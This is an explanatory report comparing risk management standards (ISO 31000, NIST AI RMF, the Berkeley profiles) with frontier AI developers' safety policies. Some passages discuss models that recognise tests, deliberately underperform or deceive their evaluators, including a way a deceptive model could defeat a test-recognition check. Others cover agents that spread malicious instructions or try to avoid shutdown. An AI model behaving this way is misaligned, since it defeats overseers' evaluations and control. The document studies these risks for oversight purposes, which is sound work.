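# Calls for frontier AI developers to adopt standard risk management frameworks

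## What ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework ask of an organisation

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, and they may be able to cause severe harm. Since 2022, a group of researchers and standards specialists has urged the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to follow established risk management standards. These standards, published by recognised bodies, set out how an organisation should identify, assess and reduce risks.

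Most of the argument concerns three documents. ISO 31000 is the general international guideline, written for any organisation and any risk. ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) advised frontier developers to begin with the NIST framework and the guidance that other researchers were writing around it, including the Berkeley Profile, a version for general-purpose models. All three documents are voluntary in themselves, and none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

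### The ISO 31000 process

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. The current edition of its guideline ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), replaced the first edition of 2009, and a draft of a third edition went to committee ballot in January 2026. The guideline offers only good practice, and ISO states that nobody can use it for certification.

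ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. The objectives are the organisation's own, so it considers harm to outsiders mainly through its obligations and the views of its stakeholders, who include anyone a decision may affect. Top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as a board, check that it does so.

The process starts with scope and context, where the organisation defines which activity it is examining, over what period and in what surroundings. It then sets its risk criteria, the terms by which it will later judge whether a risk is acceptable. These cover how much risk it may take and of what type, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will handle several risks that combine or follow one another. Because these decisions come before the assessment, it is harder to adjust the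 limit to suit the result. But ISO calls the criteria "dynamic" and expects the organisation to amend them where necessary.

The next step is identification, in which the organisation looks for risks whether or not it controls their sources. ISO suggests factors to consider, such as signs of emerging risks and the biases and assumptions of the people involved, but does not provide a list of risks to work through.

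In the analysis step, the organisation then works out how likely each event is and how bad its consequences would be, given the controls already in place and how well they work. The method can be qualitative, quantitative or a mixture. The guideline has three sentences on rare and severe events, the main worry about frontier models. They amount to a warning that such events are hard to quantify and a suggestion to combine techniques. A companion standard, IEC 31010, describes the techniques. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison led from the University of Oxford, notes that researchers have hardly explored how well those techniques suit frontier AI.

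In risk evaluation, the organisation compares the results of the analysis with its criteria. It may then decide to do nothing further, analyse the risk more, keep its existing controls, consider treatment or reconsider its objectives. AI developers also use "evaluation" for the tests they run on a model, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that those tests belong to analysis in ISO's scheme.

To treat a risk, an organisation can give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less damaging, share the loss through insurance, or make an informed decision to keep the risk. It then checks whether the treatment worked and whether the residual risk, the part that remains, is acceptable. If it is not, the organisation treats it again. When no treatment reduces the risk enough, ISO tells the organisation to record the risk and keep it under review. The guideline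 never requires the organisation to give up the activity.

Throughout this work, the organisation plans regular monitoring and reviews, names the people responsible for them, documents the process and its results, and reports to management and oversight bodies. It consults stakeholders at every step, including when it sets its criteria. How much it tells them depends partly on how sensitive the information is.

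### What changes for AI

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023. It uses the same process as ISO 31000 and lists largely the same considerations for setting risk criteria. One addition Ziosi and colleagues highlight is that an organisation should collect and review public information about comparable AI systems on the market.

The frameworks fit frontier models only loosely. Setting the scope normally involves considering what the AI system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that a developer could start with its own internal uses, which it knows well, and learn about outside uses through contracts and monitoring after release. They find no explicit treatment of reporting serious incidents in ISO/IEC 23894, and little in AI standards of this kind about safeguards that frontier developers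 commonly describe, such as filtering misuse or releasing a model in stages. They attribute these gaps partly to timing, because standards bodies wrote the documents with application-specific systems in mind and ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work, including its risk management. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts thirty-eight controls in the standard's main annex. Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard, typically for three years with an annual audit. It is easily confused with ISO/IEC 23894, but that document and ISO 31000 are guidance and are not designed for certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of how a company organises its work, but it does not show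 that a particular model is safe, because the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to develop the American framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST consulted companies and the public through a formal request for information, three workshops and two drafts, then released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. A revision is in progress. The framework defines risk by combining an event's probability with the severity of its consequences, and the harms it covers include those to society and the planet as well as to the organisation.

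NIST divides the work into four functions, and each function into categories and subcategories. Each of the 72 subcategories describes an outcome that the organisation should be able to show.

| Function | What the organisation does | Subcategories | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets the policies, roles and culture on which the other functions depend | 19 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) |
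| Map | Establishes the context, the intended uses and the possible impacts | 18 | The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance (Map 1.5) |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks it has mapped | 22 | The organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that residual risk is within its tolerance (Measure 2.6) |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and follows up | 13 | The organisation decides whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) |

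"Risk tolerance" here means the organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. It serves much the same purpose as risk criteria in ISO 31000.

NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and an organisation may select some subcategories and leave out others. If it cannot measure a risk, it should document that. The subcategories mostly lack detail about how to achieve their outcomes. Ee and colleagues favoured the framework as a starting point but saw this as a gap to fill. NIST's cybersecurity catalogue lists about 1,000 specific controls, and in October 2023 Ee and colleagues knew of no equivalent for AI.

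Some of the framework's detail is in profiles, which adapt it to one kind of technology, use or sector. NIST published the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, again under the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including false statements, leaks of private data, and help with biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. Dhiman counts more than two hundred proposed actions in the profile, each tied to one of the four functions.

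The profile's coverage of severe risks is limited because NIST confined it to risks with an empirical evidence base at the time of writing, and set aside "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Loss of human control over an AI system is not among its twelve risks. This rule is defensible for a document about products already in use in 2024, but it is less suitable for a developer whose next model may do things no earlier one could, since there may be no evidence of the risks until that model exists.

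### One process, two answers

An organisation's choice of criterion matters a great deal, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two firms each plan to release a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack that causes very large losses. Each firm identifies the risk, analyses it and estimates the chance of such an attack at 1 in 200 a year. Each then adds a safeguard that cuts the chance tenfold, leaving a residual risk of 1 in 2,000 a year.

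Firms A and B have identical models and safeguards, and both estimate their residual risk at 1 in 2,000. Firm A decided at the outset to accept a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, so it may proceed. Firm B set its limit at 1 in 10,000, so it must find further safeguards or hold the model back. Both firms have followed ISO 31000 and can show the outcomes in Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1 of the NIST framework. Firm A can also show that its residual risk is within its tolerance, as Measure 2.6 requires.

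Another way out for Firm B is to review its criteria, conclude that 1 in 10,000 was too strict, and adopt Firm A's limit. ISO's guidance allows this, but ISO expects management to tell stakeholders how much risk it will take, so a firm that followed the guidance would have to tell them about the change.

Risks also add up across firms. If ten firms each released a model with a residual risk of 1 in 2,000 a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 1 in 200 a year, the same as the risk from a single firm before it added its safeguard. Every firm could be within its own limit while the public faced a risk that none of them had judged acceptable.

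In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) object to the NIST framework because it leaves companies this kind of freedom. The framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it, and it sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company that uses it chooses its own. They would require developers to show a regulator that their activities keep certain risks below limits the regulator had set. They cite nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

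Their illustrative limit for AI-enabled cyber capabilities that lead to a major national security risk is 1 in 100,000. They give no time period, but if the limit is read as annual, it would stop both firms in the example, whose residual risk is fifty times higher. These critics credit NIST with a valuable common language, and one of them, Evan Murphy, also co-wrote the Berkeley Profile, but they object to using the framework as a substitute for binding rules.

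NIST leaves risk tolerance to the user because the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, changes as systems and norms change, and varies with an organisation's priorities and resources. NIST says an organisation should follow any limit that a law or industry guideline already sets, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance of its own. This makes sense for a framework that has to serve a hospital, a bank and a maker of hiring software, because no single number would suit all of them.

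The reasons for letting a company set its own risk tolerance are weaker when a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the firm. A company's priorities and resources may explain why it would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its own money, but they do not justify exposing other people to the same odds. NIST concedes that a framework like its own may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings until people settle how to specify tolerance. However, its text allows for policy makers to influence tolerances, and a regulator could set the limit while companies kept the rest of the process.

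Measurement is a harder problem for both. NIST observes that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. A limit of 1 in 100,000 constrains a developer only if someone can distinguish that level of risk from 1 in 2,000, and the example assumed that the firms could. Wasil and colleagues accept that new work on evidence is necessary, and propose to draw on a model's behaviour, its internal workings and how its developer trained it.

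NIST says that if an AI system's risks are unacceptable, for example when "catastrophic risks are present", its development and release "should cease" safely until the developer has those risks under sufficient control. This goes further than its critics' summary might suggest. Wasil and colleagues quote the passage and strongly agree with it, but they want a regulator to decide when it applies.

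For now, the developer decides, and the wording gives it wide discretion. The passage is in the framework's introductory part and is not one of the 72 subcategories. NIST also doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk counts as "present". If any chance above zero is enough, neither firm in the example could release its model, whatever safeguards it added. If the chance has to exceed the firm's own tolerance, Firm A can release its model.

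## The Berkeley profile for frontier developers, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity have tried to supply the detail that the NIST framework lacks for large general-purpose models. They started while NIST was still writing the framework. NIST had signalled that it was open to covering catastrophic risks but wanted guidance that developers could act on rather than high-level principles. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write such guidance in depth, so they drafted some in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*.

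They proposed text for the framework's first version only where it met certain criteria. For example, companies had to be able to fit it into their existing risk management, and auditors had to be able to check compliance even if nobody could yet measure the risk itself. The text covered misuse and other unintended uses, factors that could make a harm catastrophic, human rights, and the reporting of risks. Guidance on general-purpose AI would take longer, so they recommended a separate profile for it later.

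The Berkeley team went on to write a profile. *Future Proof?* (Barrett, 2023), a set of slides from October 2023, reported that the team had released two public drafts and received comments from more than 70 people. Version 1.0 came out in late 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. The update, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), shifted the focus from AI systems to their underlying models and added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile. It also includes more on models that manipulate people, recognise tests or deliberately underperform in them. It left AI agents for future work, and the centre published a separate profile on them in February 2026.

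### How the profile works

The profile lists NIST's subcategories in four tables, one for each function. Next to each subcategory, Barrett and colleagues give their own guidance for developers of large models and the passages from NIST's companion documents that they find most valuable. They intend developers to use the profile alongside the NIST framework or a similar standard such as ISO/IEC 23894.

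The Berkeley profile adds much more to some parts of the NIST framework than to others. It adds nothing to Map 1.4, which concerns the business value of a system. For Manage 1.3, which concerns responses to high-priority risks, it advises developers to increase the computing power for training in steps, for example by no more than threefold at a time, and to test the model after each step. The stated reason is that new abilities are hard to predict, and a developer has better options if it notices one while it is still weak.

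They treat nine steps as the minimum for anyone who uses the profile:

| Step | NIST subcategory | What a developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Make go/no-go decisions | Manage 1.1 | Update the other eight steps before it commits to a major stage of development or deployment |
| Take responsibility | Govern 2.1 | Handle the risks that it is best placed to assess and reduce |
| Set risk tolerance | Map 1.5 | Set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks |
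| Foresee uses and misuses | Map 1.1 | List likely uses and abuses, such as disinformation or help with weapons, and whom they could affect |
| Look for catastrophic potential | Map 5.1 | Ask, for example, whether one flaw could cause failures in many critical applications at once |
| Test adversarially | Measure 1.1 | Have red teams, people who try to make the model misbehave, search for dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
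| Track unmeasured risks | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 | Keep a record of important risks even if it has no way to measure them yet |
| Reduce the risks | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Use controls such as independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release |
| Report | Govern 4.2 | Tell users, regulators, affected communities and companies that build on the model about its risks |

The team tried out version 1.0 on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2023) rated the fulfilment of each step as high, medium or low, or as unclear where they found too little information. They had only public information, and they applied the guidance after the developers had finished the models. The exercise shows that outsiders can use the steps to review a company's public record, but it doesn't test whether following them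 makes a model safer.

Barrett and colleagues admit that best practice for these models is at an early stage. They drew on the available literature, stakeholders' comments, their own judgement and what companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were already doing. This keeps the guidance realistic, but part of it therefore recommends little more than the leading companies had already chosen to do. The profile doesn't cover general matters such as network security, or everything a particular industry may need.

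### Map 1.5, from one line to a threshold

The full text of NIST's Map 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Firms A and B in the earlier example both met it, with limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year.

In more than a page of added guidance, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. The thresholds should rule out any "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer hasn't adequately mitigated. They can be numerical, descriptive or both, and should reflect both the company's own risk tolerance and what people broadly regard as unacceptable for users, affected communities and society.

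The profile also includes NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. This advice appears under two subcategories, Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1, so a developer working through the profile will see it when setting its limits and again when deciding whether to proceed.

Frontier models may have abilities that their developers did not expect, so the authors suggest leaving a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers do in other fields. In their example of a threshold, a developer would commit not to build or deploy AI agents that are capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm, for instance through advanced deception, if there is also a substantial chance that the agents won't follow human intentions and the developer can't adequately prevent or detect this.

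This removes some of the vagueness. A developer that follows the guidance has to consider severe harm to outsiders, not just record how much money it is willing to lose. The example about agents is also specific enough for a board to debate whether a particular model falls under it. But the profile doesn't specify what probability is "substantial" or how wide the margin should be, so Firms A and B could still keep their different limits and both claim to have followed it.

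### Numbers for intolerable risks

A month after version 1.1, several of the same researchers published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), which proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, discrimination and loss of human oversight. It gave specific numbers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for deception.

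For weapons, they recommend uplift studies, in which one group of participants plans a fictitious attack with only the internet, another group also has the AI model, and experts score the plans. The recommended threshold for intolerable risk is an increase of at least 25 percentage points in the attackers' estimated chance of success, or in the accuracy or completeness of their plan, such as a rise in completeness from 30% to 55%. If the study instead compares participants with experts, the threshold is half the distance from a non-expert's level to an expert's, as long as that is at least 10 points.

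These thresholds are deliberately below the most severe level. Anthropic's red line at the time was a model that brought a non-expert up to the level of a human expert, and the authors wanted a lower limit. They advise against counting a model's safeguards when setting some thresholds, since users can often get around them or remove them with further training. They also warn developers not to compare a new model only with models already on the market, because the total risk could then grow with every release.

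They also allow for uncertainty in the results. Suppose a study finds an average rise of 18 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 28. The average is below the threshold of 25, but the interval extends above it, so they would want a larger study before anyone concluded that the model was acceptable.

The 25-point threshold limits capability, and the risk it allows depends on how often people attempt such attacks. Suppose one group tries every hundred years on average. A model that raised the group's chance of success by 24 points would stay under the threshold but add roughly 1 in 400 a year to the risk of a successful attack, which is more than either Firm A or Firm B would accept. If attempts were a hundred times rarer, the added risk would be about 1 in 40,000 a year, and both firms could proceed.

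Nobody has a reliable figure for the rate of attempts, which is a good reason to measure capability instead. Raman and colleagues mention a study of a related danger, pandemics caused by accidental laboratory leaks, which estimated one every 560 to 13,000 years. Critics contested that estimate despite its wide range.

The paper firmly recommends that developers not allow a model that can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. It is more tentative about how to measure this. It provisionally proposes treating the risk as intolerable if a model can tell whether it is in a test or in real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals match its developer's. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, or hide a dangerous ability until after its release.

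The paper points out a weakness in this proposal. A deceptive model could answer at random when evaluators ask whether it is in a test, and score about 50% even if it knew the answer. A score above 60% is therefore a useful warning, but a score near 50% is poor evidence of safety in the models that evaluators should worry about most.

Most of the other thresholds are qualitative. For instance, the one for cyberattacks applies when a model has "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. An example about misinformation has "x%" and "y%" in place of figures. The paper states that it does not draw explicit red lines for intolerable outcomes and that it is meant as a template for regulators and developers to complete.

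### Upstream and downstream duties

Many people use a frontier model through another company's product. Under Govern 2.1, Barrett and colleagues divide risk management work between the upstream developer, which makes the model, and downstream developers, which build on it. They say each should take on the tasks it has the information and ability to do, especially when it has much more information and ability than the others.

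The upstream developer should test for dangerous capabilities, take precautions against foreseeable misuse and give downstream companies the information they need. It should also manage the risks of research models it never plans to release. A downstream developer should assess its own use of the model, ask for any information it lacks and report serious flaws to the upstream developer. If a company built a medical advice service on a frontier model, it would check whether the advice was safe for its patients, while the model's developer would test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. A company that substantially retrains a model should also consider the upstream duties, because the retraining may have given the model new capabilities.

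This division helps with a problem Ziosi and colleagues raised, which is how to set a scope for general-purpose models. An upstream developer can examine a model's dangerous abilities without knowing every product other companies will build on it.

The division works less well once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training. Anyone can then run or modify a copy, and the developer can't shut the copies down. For models at or near the frontier, the Berkeley profile advises a staged release under Manage 2.4. The developer first offers the model only through a service it controls and watches for misuse. It publishes the weights only if no substantial harms emerge over "a sufficient time period" and it has enough confidence in its risk management. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest testing.

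A delay is useful only if the developer uses it to look for problems. The Berkeley profile doesn't specify how many months would be enough, or which test results would justify sufficient confidence. It notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok-1 model in stages before publishing the weights, but the Berkeley researchers did not know what safety tests xAI had run.

They accept that openness has benefits, including for safety, because more people can examine a model. They argue that developers can provide many of these benefits in other ways, such as by publishing more information about a frontier model or releasing the weights of smaller ones.

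### The 2026 profile for AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and may use software tools or pass work to other agents. The centre's 67-page Agentic AI profile applies the NIST framework to them. According to PPC Land's trade press article *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the six-author profile describes existing model-centred guidance as largely applicable to agents but possibly insufficient.

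Their reason is that an agent's risks depend on its tools, its surroundings and the other agents it deals with, as well as the model inside it. One agent's false output can become another's input, and malicious instructions can spread between agents much as a computer worm does. They want developers to test agents together because an agent that appears safe alone may still contribute to harm in a group. A developer that applied the nine steps only to the underlying model could miss such problems.

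The new profile has six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person is in direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. It calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions at the top two levels. It also recommends giving agents only the access their task requires. If developers can't see an agent's reasoning well enough, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and confining it. It also calls for safeguards against agents that try to avoid shutdown.

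The profile acknowledges that agents may do so much so quickly that people can't review it. Detailed logs help, but they can also amount to surveillance of users. Methods for detecting deception are still immature, and the profile notes that models have already shown they can recognise tests. This ability, which the 60% threshold concerned, makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how an agent will act in use.

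### The case for making standards mandatory

The Berkeley team did not think voluntary guidance would be enough. In 2023, Brandie Nonnecke, Anthony Barrett and Jessica Newman published a policy brief for US and EU policymakers. *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, a summary from CITRIS, Nonnecke's research institute at the University of California, lists three recommendations: governments should require developers of advanced AI to follow appropriate risk management standards, ensure sufficient evaluation of models before release, and provide for oversight and penalties when developers don't comply. Barrett specified that the evaluations should cover models with downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

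Barrett and colleagues argued in December 2023 that companies' approaches rested on competing understandings of risk, and not always on established risk management practice. They also argued that voluntary commitments depended on executives' support, which the recent leadership upheaval at OpenAI had shown to be fragile. They wanted regulators to have enough authority and resources to enforce the standards.

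Raman and colleagues add that companies should not set risk tolerances alone, since damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. They also endorse Wasil and colleagues' proposal to make developers demonstrate safety to a regulator, so the Berkeley researchers and these critics of the NIST framework want much the same thing from governments.

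If a law only made the profile mandatory, Map 1.5 would require each developer to set a risk threshold but would let it choose the level. Barrett and colleagues asked for the standards themselves to include criteria for unacceptable risk, which would close this gap if the criteria were specific enough. Regulators could adopt the 25-point threshold for weapons largely unchanged, but they would have to work out the limits for most other risks.

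## Standards against companies' own safety policies, 2023 to 2026

While the Berkeley researchers were drafting their profile, AI companies began to write their own safety policies. Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Later that year Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards in ISO and European standards bodies, published a post arguing that such policies were risk management done wrong.

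### Campos's case against scaling policies

ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had promoted scaling policies and described their usual parts. Campos compared each part with the closest step in ISO 31000. The accountability provisions roughly matched. He was most worried about a gap at the start of the process, where ISO asks an organisation to set risk criteria and the policies instead listed dangerous abilities.

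A list of a model's abilities doesn't show how likely harm is. Anthropic wrote in its policy that a model at its third safety level was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that this could mean 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a figure below 1 in 1,000. Without a figure, nobody could tell after an accident whether the company had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

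Campos had the same complaint about an ARC threshold for biological weapons, which applied once a model could bring most people with a life sciences degree up to the level of specialists with PhDs. He asked whether it would be acceptable if the model could do this for only 10% of them. The policy gave no way to answer because it had no criterion for the risk itself.

Campos also objected that the policies included no systematic search for risks, so a company would test only for the dangers it had already thought of. He noted that Chernobyl's engineers had not believed their accident was possible. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance of human extinction from models at Anthropic's third safety level. Some gave figures several times higher than 1%, and as high as 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence. Campos proposed a proper exercise,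 in which an independent body would choose the experts and publish the method.

Campos objected most sharply to what he called the "white knight clause". ARC's proposal let a company keep building a dangerous system if it believed that less careful rivals would otherwise get ahead, as long as it justified the decision to its board, its employees and the authorities. Campos argued that every company considers itself one of the careful ones, so the clause would cancel the commitment whenever it mattered. Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version of the clause.

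Campos conceded that the ISO standards were not a solution by themselves. He wrote that most people in European standardisation considered them weak, and that risk experts from fields such as medical devices considered them extremely weak. He recommended ISO/IEC 23894 or the Berkeley Profile as a starting point, to which developers could add the tests and safeguards from their own policies. The ISO 31000 guideline allows purely qualitative analysis, so Anthropic could have followed it closely without putting a number on "unlikely", the word Campos had complained about.

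### Hubinger's reply and Anthropic's later policy

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied under the post. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, and thought that nobody disputed it, but he disagreed with Campos about the politics. Hubinger expected that writing scaling policies into law would make better regulation easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic impact would keep giving governments new chances to act. He thought Campos must be assuming that dangerous AI would arrive too soon for a second attempt. Campos did think time was short, but he also expected companies to lobby for a weak version, which lawmakers would struggle to tell from a strong one as long as neither stated a level of risk.

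For about two and a half years, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped it that February. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

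The change surprised people who had taken the promise as binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times.

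Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still relies on capability thresholds. One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers automated AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if, for example, it observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of that automation. This threshold is more precise than those from 2023, but it measures the speed of research, which Anthropic doesn't convert into a likelihood of harm. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

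Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. This is closer to ISO's process than anything in the 2023 policy. But the main claims about misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) are that one kind of severe misalignment is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from another is "low". Campos had complained about the same sort of wording three years earlier.

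His objection to the white knight clause has also gained force, because rivals' behaviour is now central to the policy. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The policy then requires it to compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

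Anthropic still promises to delay in narrower cases. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases a pause is at its discretion, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026).

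In November, Anthropic postponed a release to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". So a company can pause without a binding rule, even in a competitive market. But outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. ISO's advice to set criteria before the assessment is meant to avoid this problem.

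Hubinger was right that governments would get further chances to act. California has since passed SB 53, a law on frontier models that Anthropic's policy mentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists mandatory risk assessment as the first of them. It is much harder to establish whether scaling policies made any of this easier, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. However, the voluntary promise weakened before any equivalent legal duty replaced it, which is closer to what Campos feared.

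### A risk tolerance with measurable indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the companies' approach than Campos's earlier post might suggest. It retains the "if-then" structure of scaling policies, in which a dangerous ability triggers a safeguard. It adds a risk tolerance above that structure, so that a company can explain why a particular safeguard is enough for a particular ability.

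Ideally, a company expresses its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, it can describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability. The company then chooses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users get around the safeguards, is a proxy for how strong the safeguards are. Setting any two of the risk tolerance, the risk indicator's threshold and the control indicator's threshold determines the third.

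In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the model. This is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

To see how the parts fit together, suppose that a model has passed 60% and that its developer has estimated the following, with all figures invented:

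| | Without level 3 | With level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that criminals steal the model | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a theft leads to $500 million in damage | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk through theft | 2% | 0.4% |
| Yearly risk through ordinary use of the model | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Approximate total | 2.5% | 0.9% |

Level 3 brings the total under 1%, so the developer may continue. If it could not reach level 3, the framework would require it to pause development. If a regulator lowered the tolerance to 0.4%, no amount of protection against theft would be enough, because ordinary use alone carries a 0.5% risk. The developer would have to prevent more misuse by its customers or limit the model's abilities. A policy that only paired the Cybench score with a security level would not show that these measures were needed.

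The approach depends on the estimates in the table, which Campos and colleagues suggest getting from structured surveys of experts. For example, experts could estimate which task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these links between abilities and risks are still hard to establish. Benchmarks also become outdated, because once most new models score above 60%, the threshold no longer separates the more dangerous ones from the rest.

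The paper addresses the objection that this process would delay releases. Most of the work doesn't need the finished model, so a company can set its risk tolerance, model the risks and prepare safeguards before the final training run, when it is also under less commercial pressure. In principle, Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance, and they ask companies to publish their own only because regulators have not done so. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set one in this form.

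### Five company policies beside the standards

In October 2025 Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. Campos was a co-author, so where the comparison supports his earlier criticism, it is not fully independent. But it gives the companies more credit than he had.

| Matter | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
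|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | An explicit definition, often the probability of harm combined with its severity | Usually implicit; OpenAI refers to the risk a model adds to a baseline |
| Thresholds | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences | Dangerous abilities, or outcomes in Meta's case, with little explanation of the choice |
| Search for risks | A broad procedure with no fixed list | Mostly a fixed list, though Meta also holds workshops to find new risks |
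| Triggers for closer testing | Rare | Microsoft and Anthropic start with a lighter check and test further if it gives cause for concern |
| Serious incidents | No explicit treatment in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 | Reporting procedures at some companies, including Microsoft and Anthropic |
| Outside testing | Rare | Provided for by some companies, such as OpenAI |

Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, which was one of the clearest reasons any company gave for its thresholds. Even so, Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether level 4 for weapons and level 4 for AI research represented the same amount of risk. A company that cannot compare its levels may spend most of its effort on the smaller danger.

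The companies' strengths are mostly practical. Google gives a model extra tools during tests so the results reflect what people could later build with it. Microsoft assesses risk before and after it applies safeguards, as safety standards advise, but few competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues worked from published policies and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

The standards are more abstract than the companies' policies and change more slowly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while ISO reviews its standards on a five-year cycle. But a company that can quickly improve its policy can also remove promises from it. The consensus process that makes ISO slow also prevents any one developer from rewriting the guideline when it becomes inconvenient.

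### Could anyone justify a number?

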